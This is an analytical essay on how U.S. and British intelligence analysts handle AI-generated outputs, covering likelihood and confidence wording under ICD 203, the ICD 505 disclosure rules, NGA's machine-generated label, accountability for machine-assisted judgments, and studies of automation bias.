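Analysts have less freedom than models to decline to answer because, under ICD 203, they should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst whose model declined to answer may still have to give a judgment, and can give a likelihood with low confidence and name the missing information. A model's answer of "50%" needs a similar explanation if the model had no relevant information. If the analyst reports the figure as "roughly even chance" without explanation, readers may think that strong evidence on each side balances out.

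### The Turing Institute's study of decision-makers

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues to find out how analysts should tell senior officials about uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence. AI-enriched intelligence is any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials had to use invented results from a classifier to respond to a threat to an election.

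The officials examined the AI results much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause, and they wanted other sources to corroborate its findings before they took high-stakes action. A few asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to make a decision.

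The study made six recommendations:

- The British body that sets analytic standards should write guidance with standard terms for AI-related limitations, and decide when products should mention AI at all.
- Products should be understandable to readers without technical knowledge, with further detail available on request.
- The government's training academy for analysts should work out what training they need and develop it.
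- Decision-makers and their staff should have basic briefings on AI and on how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI-enriched intelligence.
- The government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis, leaving individual organisations to approve each use.

Hughes and colleagues also proposed a way to simplify technical measures in stages for the reader. The analyst would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data. The analyst would reduce these to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help the analyst choose the likelihood term and the wording on analytic confidence.

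The last step fits ICD 203 poorly. In the detector example, an agency might have tested the system on thousands of relevant scenes and know precisely that 27% of its alerts are right. The likelihood that an alert marks a real target would be low, but confidence in that estimate would be high. A single rating cannot convey both, and "low statistical confidence" would suggest that the agency did not know how well its detector worked. An analyst following ICD 203 would do better to base the likelihood on the error rates and base rate, and the confidence statement on the quality of the testing.

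The exercise involved only 16 people and one scenario, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they were being observed. The researchers also expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar. The officials' caution may have faded since January 2024, but the need to serve both technical and non-technical readers has probably changed less.

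### Adopting, adjusting or reporting a model's number

An analyst who receives a model score can use it as the likelihood, adjust it based on other evidence, or report it separately from the analyst's own judgment.

The case for adopting the number is that people often make estimates worse by adjusting them. Hughes and colleagues cite decades of research, much of it from medicine and psychology, in which statistical tools reliably improved human decisions. A tested number is also easy to trace. If an agency has found that 27% of a detector's alerts are right in scenes like this one, and the analyst knows nothing else about the scene, the analyst has no good reason to write anything but "unlikely".

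A model's number must be the probability of the exact statement in the product, and recent tests on similar cases must support it. Many important judgments can't meet these conditions. An agency can test a detector on thousands of images, but it doesn't have thousands of similar cases on which to test a model's "70%" for a coup. It could score the model on many past political events, but the model may have learned their outcomes during training, which would make its forecasts look more accurate than they are.

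Analysts also usually have information the model lacks. ICD 203 requires analysis to draw on all available sources, so an analyst who ignored a relevant report to preserve the model's number would not meet the standard. Suppose a human source reports a launcher near the flagged scene, and such reports have been four times as common when a launcher was present as when it was not. If the source and the detector make independent errors, the chance of a launcher rises from 27% to about 60%, and the right term becomes "likely".

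Analysts who adjust a score can count the same evidence twice. The agency may have taken the image because of the source's report. An analyst who raised the base rate for that reason, and then adjusted the result for the same report, would reach 85%, or "very likely". This mistake is easier to make with a language model, which may already have processed the report before producing its score. Analysts can also adjust selectively, lowering the scores that surprise them and leaving the others alone. Writing down the starting figure, each change and the reason for it would let a supervisor catch both errors.

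Reporting the model's score separately is the most transparent choice, and it is especially useful when the model and the analyst disagree. If a well-tested model gives a 70% chance of an attack and the analyst estimates 30%, readers may want to know about the disagreement and the reasons for it. But two figures can confuse them. One of the British interviewees thought a report had gone wrong if it required any skill or interpretation from the reader. Readers who already mix up likelihood and confidence would have a third quantity to interpret, and some would trust whichever looked most precise.

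The analyst should normally adjust the number and give readers one likelihood, since ICD 203 asks for a judgment based on all the evidence. Adoption is then the special case in which there is nothing to adjust. The model's result deserves separate mention when it is a major part of the evidence or contradicts the analyst's conclusion, and the product should describe it by its tested performance instead of its raw score. For the launcher, the product might read:

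> A mobile launcher is likely at the site (about 60%). We have moderate confidence in this judgment because a human source and an image classifier independently indicate a launcher, but cloud hides part of the scene. In tests on similar scenes, the classifier found 90% of launchers and gave false alarms on 5% of scenes without one.

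## Telling readers that AI contributed

An analyst can cite every source correctly without telling readers that a machine wrote the first draft. A citation points to the evidence for one claim, while a disclosure describes how people and machines made the product. Suppose a model drafts a key judgment and the analyst then finds four reports that support it. The endnotes will properly list the reports and omit the model, so readers would learn only from a disclosure that the analyst looked for support after the conclusion was drafted.

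### From "appropriate transparency" to a duty to inform

In its 2020 principles, the Intelligence Community promised "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers" (the readers of intelligence) about its AI methods, applications and uses. The promise is limited by security, technology and what law and policy allow agencies to release. An agency could keep it by briefing its main readers on AI once a year, without stating in individual reports that AI contributed to them.

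The U.S. Intelligence Community's framework, published with the principles, is more specific. One of its questions is how outputs are marked "to clearly show that they came from an AI", which assumes that agencies do mark them. Others are whether consumers can tell which version of a system was used, and whether the agency has explained that machine errors may differ from human ones. That explanation matters to a reader who has worked with human analysts for years, because a classifier might mistake a shadow for a bomber, an error that someone who can identify bombers at a glance is unlikely to make.

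In October 2024, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, the companion to National Security Memorandum 25, barred agencies from issuing analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless a warning made this clear to readers. It also presumed that using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence was "high-impact". Agencies had to assess the risks of high-impact uses, test the system in realistic conditions and have people review its use periodically. The word "solely" weakened the warning rule, because an analyst who added one paragraph to a machine's report could argue that no warning was necessary.

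ICD 505, ODNI's directive, has a lower threshold. It requires a notice, such as a watermark, whenever someone receives IC data "produced or substantially influenced by IC AI", which covers AI-assisted work as well as work that no person touched. This requirement became more important in June 2026, when the White House rescinded the Biden memorandum and, apparently, the 2024 framework with it. The new memorandum has no rule on telling readers about AI. ICD 505's notification clause does not refer to the rescinded documents, so it should still be in force.

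The clause makes an exception where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods "prevent notification". Naming a model and its settings might reveal too much, but an agency would find it hard to show that security prevents it from using the label "AI-assisted". However, ODNI did not specify who decides whether the exception applies or require anyone to record the decision.

ODNI also did not specify who must inform the recipients. It could be the analyst, the manager of the AI tool or the office that sends out the product, and each might assume that another has done it. The IC's Chief AI Officer is accountable for implementing ICD 505 and can issue standards under it, and so could settle this without amending the directive.

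ODNI gives a watermark only as an example of a notice, and the word has several meanings. A visible mark across a page is lost when someone copies a paragraph into another document. Hidden data attached to a file can record the model and version, but it usually disappears when someone retypes or pastes the text. Developers can also make a language model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect. Rewriting weakens the pattern. Readers also cannot see it, so a hidden watermark alone would not tell them that AI contributed.

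### Four tests of "substantially influenced"

ODNI did not define "substantially influenced". An agency could measure influence by how much of the text a machine wrote or by how much the machine affected the conclusion. These measures often give different results.

| What the AI did | Machine-made text in the product | Possible effect on the main judgment | Should readers be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
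| Corrected spelling | A few letters | Almost none | No |
| Translated a key intercept | One quotation | Large, if the judgment depends on the wording | Yes, unless a linguist checked the passage |
| Chose which reports the analyst read | None | Large, but hard to measure | Yes, if the analyst relied on the selection |
| Drafted a key judgment | One sentence | Large | Yes |

Spelling correction is the easy case, but even that can go wrong. A tool that changes "the army has not withdrawn" to "the army has now withdrawn" reverses the meaning. A disclosure rule would not help, because an analyst would undo the change if they noticed it and would have no reason to disclose it if they didn't.

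The machine produced the English transcript of the intercept, so anyone who receives the transcript should also receive a notice. Whether readers of the finished product need one depends on how the analyst used the transcript. Suppose a general says something that could mean either "we will leave on Friday" or "we may leave on Friday", and the model translated this as "will". If the analyst's main judgment is that the unit will move on Friday, the translation has substantially influenced that judgment. If the general's remark only confirms what three other sources reported, the translation probably has not. If a linguist listens to the recording and confirms the verb, there is also much less need for a notice, because the product then relies on the linguist's reading.

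It is harder to decide what to tell readers when a model chose which reports the analyst read. Suppose a model reduces 400 reports to 20, and the analyst reads all 20 carefully and writes every word of the paper. The model may still have influenced the conclusion more than a drafting tool would have. Without knowing what was in the other 380 reports, the analyst cannot apply the natural test, which is whether they would have reached a different judgment without the model.

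If every search tool counted as a substantial influence, almost every product would need a notice. A more sensible rule would distinguish tools that rank reports from tools that remove them. An analyst with a ranked list can keep reading, try other searches and look for contrary evidence. If the analyst receives only 20 reports selected by a model, that selection determines what evidence the analyst considers, and readers should know that.

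A key judgment drafted by a model is the clearest case for disclosure, even after heavy editing. An analyst might replace every word of "The government will probably accept the ceasefire" and keep the conclusion. A rule based on the share of machine-written text would then require no notice, while a rule based on where the conclusion came from still would. The exception would be if the analyst had reached the same view independently, for example in a note written before opening the draft.

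AI's effect on the conclusion is a better measure of its contribution than the number of words it wrote, because readers act on a product's judgments, not its prose. It is also harder to apply, since software can count machine-written words, but only the analyst can say how a draft affected the argument, and even the analyst may not know.

### Finished products as "IC data"

The notification clause applies to "IC data", another term that ODNI left undefined in ICD 505. If the term covers only datasets and the raw output of AI systems, the clause would require telling an analyst that AI translated an intercept, but not telling the president that AI drafted a key judgment.

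The narrow reading has some support in the text. ICD 505 names the directives on analytic standards and sourcing, which use the term "analytic product", so its use of a different term appears deliberate. The sentence just before the notification clause makes staff responsible for "the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that come from using AI, which suggests that ICD 505 distinguishes analysis from data.

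The broad reading is more persuasive. A watermark is a natural way to mark a document or image that someone will look at. Under ICD 206's broad definition of a source, a finished assessment becomes a parcel of data or information as soon as another analyst uses it. The narrow reading would also leave out the readers who are least able to find out how a product was made. An agency can avoid the dispute by applying the clause to its finished products.

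### The exemption for free public AI

The notification clause does not apply to free, unmodified public AI that staff use lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. Only ICD 505's IC-wide risk management rules cover such tools.

The clause therefore does not require analysts to tell readers when an idea for a key judgment came from a free chatbot on the open internet. They must tell readers if the idea came from a version that the agency bought and installed on a classified network. Readers need disclosure more in the first case, because the agency has probably tested its own version and knows less about the free one. Security rules limit the problem, because analysts cannot put secret reports into a public website. They can still ask a public chatbot for background, hypotheses or a better way to phrase an argument.

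Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. If an agency installed a free one on its own computers without changing it, the exemption, read literally, could cover that model even while it summarises secret reports. If the agency trained it further on intelligence reports, the exemption would no longer apply. It is unclear whether connecting the model to a classified database, or adding hidden instructions to every request, also counts as modifying it.

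ICD 505 has two narrower exemptions. The first covers testing a product that an agency is considering buying, as long as the agency does not otherwise use it in operations. An analyst who copies a trial system's answer into a real assessment has gone beyond testing. The second covers AI provided by a parent department, such as the Defense Department, if nobody uses it for intelligence purposes and it does not run on IC networks. A department's chatbot for travel claims is exempt until an analyst uses it to draft a paper.

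The risk management rules were originally a partial safeguard because they had to include the 2024 framework's restrictions, such as the ban on unmarked analysis based only on AI. They also covered free public tools. The safeguard became uncertain when the White House rescinded the Biden memorandum. An analyst can still treat ICD 203's standard on identifying the "methodologies" behind a judgment as a reason to disclose the use of AI.

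### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

NGA, the imagery agency, introduced the best-known notice in 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described a template that surrounds every machine-generated product and includes the words "machine-generated GEOINT". He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 IC organisations to use such a label routinely, and said that the products reached the secretary of defense and the president.

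The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine did the "exploitation" of the image (finding and identifying what is in it) or the "dissemination" (sending the product to readers). Software fills in the matrix from information about each product. A reader may want a person to look at the image if a classifier identified a submarine in it, but has little reason to worry about machine error if an experienced analyst identified the submarine and software only distributed the result.

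Whitworth's description of human involvement was less precise than the matrix. He said that a labelled product "has not been touched by human hands" and was "100 percent machine-generated". That cannot be true of a product in which a machine handled only the dissemination. In the same talk he said that targeting, warning and navigation safety may require a person to double-check the model's work. A reader would need to know whether anyone had done so for a given product, and could not tell from the term "machine-generated". People also trained the model, and someone probably chose which places it should watch.

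NGA did not release the template or its full wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the model's version, its error rate or the date of its last test. Whitworth said the aim was to let commanders and officials assess a product, ask more questions and understand the risk. A reader who learns only that a machine found the submarine can ask more questions, but has no basis for deciding how much to discount the finding.

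NGA already collects some of the missing information through a separate programme, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. In Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, an on-the-record interview from late 2024, Whitworth said that models move up through four levels. The first covers documentation, staff certification and the training regimen. The second adds the data used to build the model, and the third compares its outputs with its inputs. He did not expect any model to reach the fourth level for a while. The aim was for anyone wanting to use a model to "know the rigor it's been through". In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that by May 2025 NGA had accredited two models and set criteria for a model card, a standard summary of a model's properties. Printing the accreditation level beside "machine-generated GEOINT" would take one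 extra line and give readers some idea of quality.

NGA has announced no change to the label since. Its new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that the agency was finishing a "blueprint" for its use of AI that would also cover AI governance, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). She promised that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", which implies they may not be in the loop on others. No other IC agency appears to have announced a comparable label. The CIA has said publicly that it used AI to generate an intelligence report, but it has not said how it marked that report for readers.

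### Arguments for and against telling readers

The main argument for disclosure is that it lets readers take the machine's role into account. This matters because, in Martin's terms, readers have delegated their sense-making to the service. Disclosure can also reveal that two agencies agree partly because the same model drafted both papers.

Keeping a record of AI use also makes errors easier to trace. Suppose an agency discovers in June that its translation model has been confusing "brigade" with "battalion" since an update in March. If each affected product has a record of the model and version, the agency can find them all and send corrections. Otherwise, staff have to search three months of products for the mistake. The record does not have to appear on the page. An agency could keep it in the file's metadata and show readers only a short notice.

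Critics can reply that labels stop being informative once nearly every product has one. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 weekly products depend heavily on machine output that nobody checked. If the agency labels only those ten, readers know which products need care. If it labels all 95 products in which AI played any part, a labelled product has about an 11% chance of being one of the ten, barely higher than the 10% chance for a product picked at random.

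Labeling work as AI-assisted may also lead readers to discount good work. A well-tested classifier may count aircraft more accurately than a tired person, and an official who ignores its count because of the label is then less well informed. Analysts may hide their use of AI if they expect readers or supervisors to think less of them for it.

Labels can also reveal methods. If a notice said that a particular model detects a particular launcher under camouflage netting, an adversary who obtained the product would learn which netting to replace. That risk is a good reason to keep the details in a restricted record, but a much weaker reason to omit a general notice, since the CIA and NGA have both said publicly that they use AI.

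### What experiments show about AI labels

Experiments support parts of both cases, though most of their participants were members of the public. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered participants' ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

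Critics worry about this kind of discounting. The label lowered trust in both true and false headlines, whereas a helpful label would lower trust in false ones more. Altay and Gilardi found that this happened because people assumed AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. Readers of intelligence might assume the same about a paper in which AI only translated one source, so a notice should state what the AI did.

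Trust in the person who discloses can fall too. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI at work, including analysts, supervisors and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed their AI use than in those who did not. In one experiment, disclosure reduced students' trust in a professor by about 16%. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and across different wordings. It fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

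An analyst therefore has a short-term reason not to disclose AI's contribution but a long-term reason to disclose it. NGA avoids this conflict by having software generate the notice, so the analyst doesn't have to decide. This works less well when AI has influenced an argument, because software cannot measure that influence.

Labeling a message as AI-written does not always change how much it persuades readers. For the 2025 paper *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label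 believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far participants changed their views or how accurate they thought the message was.

The two results on accuracy are compatible. A reader can judge an argument about student athletes on its merits, but has to take a headline largely on trust. Intelligence is closer to the headline when it reports a fact from a secret source, and closer to the argument when its conclusion rests on evidence the reader already knows. A label may therefore make readers too wary of an AI's aircraft count without affecting how persuasive they find its account of what a foreign leader wants, even though the account is harder to test.

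Studies of advice measure behaviour more directly. Researchers ask people for an estimate, give them advice and let them revise it. They then calculate the weight of advice, which is 0 if people ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully:

> Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used this measure in *Algorithm appreciation*, published in 2019. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. The average weight they gave the advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. At those averages, someone who first estimated 10,000 troops and received advice of 14,000 would move to 11,800 with the algorithm label and 11,200 with the human one.

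Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who worked on national security for the US government. These professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The experiments predate modern language models, and professionals may have become more trusting since. But the finding fits with how cautious senior officials were in the British exercise by Hughes and colleagues. Such caution is useful only if officials can find out how well the system works.

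A notice should therefore state what the machine did, what a person checked and, where possible, how well the system performs on similar material. For a model-drafted key judgment, it might read:

> A language model drafted the first key judgment from 40 reports. The analyst read the 12 reports cited and searched the rest for contrary evidence, then changed "very likely" to "likely".

### How a notice disappears

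A clear notice can still disappear when one product cites another. Suppose NGA issues a machine-generated product on Monday that marks a missile launcher at a military base, with the label in the border. On Tuesday an analyst at another agency writes "Imagery shows a launcher at the base" and cites the NGA product in an endnote, which gives the originator, title and date but not the label. On Wednesday a language model condenses Tuesday's paper for a senior official and writes "A launcher is at the base." The official now has a plain statement of fact, two steps removed from the only notice that a classifier made the identification.

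If NGA put its notice in the source descriptor as well as the border, ICD 206, the sourcing directive, would require the Tuesday analyst to carry the notice over or explain the change. That requirement doesn't cover a notice that appears only as a graphic.

ICD 505 can be read as requiring a new notice at each step. If Tuesday's main judgment depends on the launcher, AI has substantially influenced that paper too, even though a person wrote all of it. But the analyst has to realise this to add the notice. The directive's rule on tracing data doesn't help, because it applies to the inputs and outputs of AI systems, not to papers that people write afterwards. ODNI requires agencies to design AI to carry forward the handling requirements of the data it analyses, where appropriate and feasible. If a notice of AI use counted as a handling requirement, Wednesday's summarising tool would have to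 preserve it.

The notice should appear in every later product as long as the judgment depends on a machine's result that nobody has independently checked. Keeping every notice permanently would recreate the problem of labels everywhere. If an imagery analyst examines Monday's image and identifies the launcher, Tuesday's paper can cite the image and that analyst's assessment and omit the notice.

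Sharing with allies adds another step at which notices can disappear. In May 2026, a NATO official said the alliance needed policies for sharing AI-generated intelligence among its members (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). At the time, the 32 countries were sharing commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. An American notice will be of little use to an ally whose reporting format has no place for it.

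## Responsibility for a machine-assisted judgment

An agency can notify readers that a language model drafted a key judgment, but someone must still answer for the judgment if it proves poorly supported. The analyst who approved the text is the obvious person to hold responsible, although analysts rarely choose which model their agency buys or how many machine drafts they receive in a morning, and a supervisor may undo their corrections.

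### Authorship, responsibility, accountability and control

Suppose a language model writes, "The navy will probably resume patrols in the strait next month." An analyst checks the sentence against two reports and approves it, a supervisor releases the paper, and the ships stay in port.

Authorship belongs to whoever composed the words or reached the conclusion, which here was mostly the model. Responsibility is the duty to make sure something is sound. It applies before anyone knows how events turn out, as when the analyst had to decide whether two reports were enough. Accountability is the obligation to explain a result afterwards and, if necessary, accept the consequences. Control is the practical power to change the result. The analyst could have rewritten the sentence, and the supervisor could have held the paper back. But if a fault had made the model skip every report about fuel shortages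 in the fleet, only the agency's technical staff could have fixed it.

Someone can be accountable without being to blame. Events that analysts correctly call "very unlikely" still happen up to one time in five, so an analyst who did everything properly may have to explain a surprise.

Organisations often make one person accountable for work that another produced. A minister answers for a speech that an aide wrote, and people accept this because the minister could read it first and change any line. The arrangement is harder to justify when AI gives one person more text to approve than anyone could read with care, because that person is just as accountable but has less control.

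### What ICD 505 requires of people and tools

Under ICD 505, IC personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes that they derive from insights gained with AI. ODNI did not define "responsible" or "accountable". The word "remain" suggests that the rule preserves an existing duty, so an analyst cannot pass any of that duty to a machine or its maker. However, "IC personnel" includes supervisors, data scientists and agency heads as well as analysts, and the rule does not divide the responsibility among them.

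Other duties make the rule easier to defend. Staff must understand the appropriate use of each AI system they use and are accountable for keeping to it. If an agency approved a model only for press articles, an analyst who uses it to summarize human-source reports breaches this duty, even if the summary is perfect. Staff must also be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings when appropriate.

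Agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206 where relevant. For a summarising tool, that could mean locking the source descriptors so that the model cannot reword them.

The phrase "able to" could mean only that staff are permitted to reject a finding, in which case an agency complies by not forbidding it. It could also require agencies to give staff the time, access to the underlying reports and training they need to recognise a bad answer and reject it. The second reading fits the rest of the directive better, since ODNI also requires agency heads to ensure that their staff have basic AI skills.

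ODNI put the duties on appropriate use and on rejecting findings under the clause about notifying people who receive AI-influenced data. This makes practical sense because people are unlikely to challenge a machine's finding if they don't know a machine produced it. These duties don't apply to the free public chatbots that ICD 505 exempts, but an analyst who uses one still has to meet ICD 203.

### The argument for holding the analyst responsible

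ICD 505 does not give reasons for the rule. Applied to an analyst, the case for it has three premises:

1. The analyst issues the judgment.
2. Anyone who issues a judgment must be able to explain and defend it.
3. The analyst can inspect the AI's contribution and reject it.

It is therefore fair to hold the analyst responsible. This depends on the ordinary idea of fairness that people should answer for what they put forward if they understood it well enough and could have done otherwise. The premise about explanation supports the claim that the analyst understood the judgment well enough, and the premise about inspection supports the claim that the analyst could have done otherwise.

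Strictly speaking, the agency issues an analytic product. Other people review the draft, and the finished paper carries the agency's name. In Martin's account of intelligence as delegation, decision-makers delegate to a service, whose officers are responsible for collecting information and processing it in ways that readers cannot. The service as a whole owes the reader a sound assessment. The analyst, who usually proposed the judgment and knows the evidence best, still shares responsibility for it as one of several people who issued it.

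A proposal in the same CIA journal would make it even harder to identify who issues a judgment. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes human-machine teams that collect, analyze and disseminate intelligence at the same time, with each activity adapting to the others. A judgment could then reach a reader while its evidence was still coming in, and change an hour later, without anyone deciding that it was finished. The proposal is not agency policy, since CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026) prints a notice that its articles express their authors' views.

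The premise about explanation is sound, but it doesn't require analysts to explain how a model works. If a model finds a report that the fleet's fuel depots are empty, the analyst can defend the judgment by pointing to the report, as they could if a colleague had found it. Defending the judgment is harder when the model's output is itself the evidence, such as when a model detects a pattern in ship movements that no person can see. The analyst then has to defend relying on the model, much as a doctor relies on a blood test without being able to repeat the chemistry. The doctor can point to thousands of earlier tests with known results. An analyst may be able to point to a similar record for a well-tested classifier, but not for a language model's prediction of a coup.

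McMahon's proposed amendment to ICD 203 would require analysts to be able to explain their own reasoning. In the coup example, an analyst whose only reason is the model's answer would not meet that requirement and should not issue the judgment.

Whether an analyst can inspect and reject the AI's contribution depends on the time and access the office provides. An analyst with a full day for one summary and access to every report behind it can do both, but with ten minutes the same analyst can reject the summary and not properly inspect it. Security rules can also prevent inspection, because a model may have drawn on reports from a programme for which the analyst has no clearance. ICD 505 extends the IC's "responsibility to provide" information to AI outputs and the data that AI uses, but keeps the existing exemptions for especially sensitive material.

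### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the importance of the task justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, such as when an analyst doesn't open an image because a classifier found nothing in it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's incorrect advice. An analyst with this bias may fail to reject a machine's answer despite having the time and authority to do so, which weakens the argument for holding the analyst responsible.

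Automation bias may also weaken the skill people need to resist it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and keep it through experience, and that automation bias replaces judgment with deference. If the same is true of analysts, an analyst who has started every paper from a machine's draft may never learn to recognise a bad draft.

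Kahn and colleagues tested how often future officers follow wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point each identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

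They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The results below are for the easier trials, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
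| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The totals in the first two rows include trials with right advice as well as wrong, so those rows understate how often wrong advice misled people. The estimate in the last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. By that estimate, wrong advice misled cadets about one time in twelve, and the public between one time in six and one in five.

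The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. This is how analysts should treat a tool, and it gives agencies another reason to tell analysts how well each tool has performed.

Kahn and colleagues treat a failure to switch to the right answer as algorithm aversion, meaning unjustified distrust of a machine. They conclude that both groups were more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. This probably overstates the distrust, because their count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who was already right had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 such trials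 in total, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet, and the researchers counted 516. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

A rule that simply encouraged analysts to distrust machines would also cause errors, and such errors can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Logg and colleagues found a milder version of the problem among national security professionals, whose forecasts were less accurate because they discounted an algorithm's advice.

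The West Point result suggests that training may help, but it does not prove that training caused the difference between cadets and the public. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, little better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but the surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets may differ from other young people in unmeasured ways. The experiment also did not test errors of omission.

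The researchers prepared the advice themselves and only labeled it as coming from an AI, so the results do not depend on any particular model's ability. A current language model can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which could make the answer harder to reject than a bare recommendation. And an analyst weighing reports about a foreign leader's intentions has no guide to check the answer against.

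The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 participants in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a pattern similar to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore make analysts more confident without making them better at spotting errors. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison argues for training all-source analysts in AI literacy. To help reduce automation bias, such training should include practice on outputs that contain mistakes.

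Better tools don't eliminate automation bias. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a tool gets one sentence in 500 wrong, an analyst may check its work for weeks, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by projecting images of weapons onto scans of harmless bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. An agency could plant known errors in practice summaries for the same purpose.

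Automation bias also changes who can foresee an error. Suppose 50 analysts each check 200 machine-written statements a week, 5% of the statements are wrong, and the analysts catch 90% of the errors. Each analyst then misses an average of one error a week. The analysts cannot know which statements those will be, but the head of the agency can predict about 50 missed errors a week across the office. Analysts should answer for careless checking, but whoever set up the process is responsible for the decision to accept 50 errors a week.

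### Too much output to check

Even an analyst with no automation bias needs enough time to check each alert. If a system produces 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift, an analyst who does nothing else has eight minutes for each. If the agency doubles the number of alerts, the time falls to four minutes, which may be enough to open an image but not to compare it with last week's. The analyst is still accountable for every alert, even though a manager decided how many there would be.

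A common reply is that professionals have always had to decide what deserves their attention. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that intelligence is now limited mainly by how well people set priorities, combine signals and apply judgment at speed, rather than by collection or even analysis. On this view, an analyst who cannot check everything should check whatever would do the most harm if wrong. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* adds that analytic standards are compatible with fast military operations because they rest on principles of critical thinking that apply anywhere.

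Both points are right but limited. An analyst can state an assumption or consider an alternative in a few minutes, but good thinking habits do not give the analyst the hours needed to open hundreds of reports, and setting priorities leaves some output unchecked. The honest options are to send out fewer products, to tell readers what nobody checked, or to have a senior official accept the risk. An analyst can choose the first only if a manager allows it.

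Edmondson's article on judgment under time pressure supports shifting some of the responsibility upwards. He describes the pressures that digital platforms place on judgment as "structural rather than intentional". A platform that rewards speed favours analysts who think less carefully, even though nobody orders them to. He proposes making "posture choice" explicit, which he argues would strengthen professional discipline and reduce the risk of failure before it spreads. In practice, a team could decide before starting a paper whether it needs a quick answer or a deep one, and record the choice. A reviewer could then ask why the team had chosen a quick answer on a question of war, and the analyst would have evidence that the team had agreed to the shortcut.

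Leaders decide for whole agencies how much risk to accept in adopting new technology. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in June that the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Accepting more risk for speed may be the right decision, since people also die when intelligence is slow. But some of the resulting errors will appear in the work of analysts who had no part in the decision, and it would be unfair to treat each error as a personal lapse.

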